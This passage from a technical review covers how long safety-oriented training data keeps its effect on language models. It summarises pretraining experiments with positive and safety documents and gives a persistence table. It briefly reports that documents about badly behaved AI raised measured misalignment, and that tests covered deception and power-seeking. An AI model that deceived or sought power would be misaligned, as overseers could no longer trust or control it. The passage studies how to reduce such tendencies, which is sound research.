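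Timing made only a small difference. In a separate comparison after fine-tuning, the rate was 13.2% for the model trained on positive documents throughout pretraining. It was 15.2% for a model trained on them only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. A developer could therefore train an existing model on such documents without repeating its pretraining.

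However, the effect of pretraining does not always persist. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the pretrained model's misalignment rate from 45% to 51%, but after fine-tuning that model was less misaligned than the ordinary one. The positive effect may have lasted partly because the later training did not counteract it. The fine-tuning data focused on misuse and toxic content, while the test questions concerned deception and power-seeking. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) makes the related argument that if two tendencies from pretraining lead to identical behavior during fine-tuning, fine-tuning cannot favor one over the other.

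In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the positive documents survived further training on harmless tasks, but the documents did not stop narrowly harmful fine-tuning from causing broader misbehavior. They also lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, and they added millions of new documents rather than changing loss weights. Even the smaller set contained about 500 million tokens, while the 200 refusals in the running case contain only 40,000 at 200 tokens each. A developer would therefore need to generate far more text on the same theme.

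Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to add safety material to the pretraining of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They rewrote harmful web text to explain the dangers, turned some of it into refusals, and introduced this material at the start of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens. They trained another model only on safe text. After instruction tuning and one epoch on harmless math problems, the model given the safety material from the 20% point was the safest under ordinary sampling.

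Some versions also marked harmful text with a special token, much as conditional training does. When the researchers used that token to filter the model's output, introducing the safety data at the beginning of training worked best. Starting earlier also meant using more safety data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. But the model with the most safety data was not always the safest, which suggests that timing matters too.

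### How long each method should last

The table summarizes how long each kind of emphasis should last and how strong the evidence is.

| Situation | Expected persistence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss weights, one to three epochs | Most of the effect remains | Moderate; no direct test of fading in text generation |
| Loss weights or copies on fully fitted data | Influence on top choices fades | Strong for small classifiers, weak for language models |
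| Weights on competing answers that the model cannot separate by context | Lasts | Strong theory, few direct tests |
| New examples near the model's mistakes | Lasts while they remain in the training data | Moderate for one to three epochs; theory beyond that |
| Removal of harmful or contradictory examples | Lasts unless similar data return | Moderate for short runs |
| Removal of surplus ordinary examples | Lasts if they were near the boundary | Weak for language models |
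| Safety constraints and token penalties | Last while active, with some drift | Moderate, for up to 20 epochs |
| Loss weights with a heavier-tailed loss | Last on fitted data | Strong theory, tests on image classifiers |
| New safety text before fine-tuning | Partly survives later training that does not oppose it | Moderate; small models and few repeated runs |
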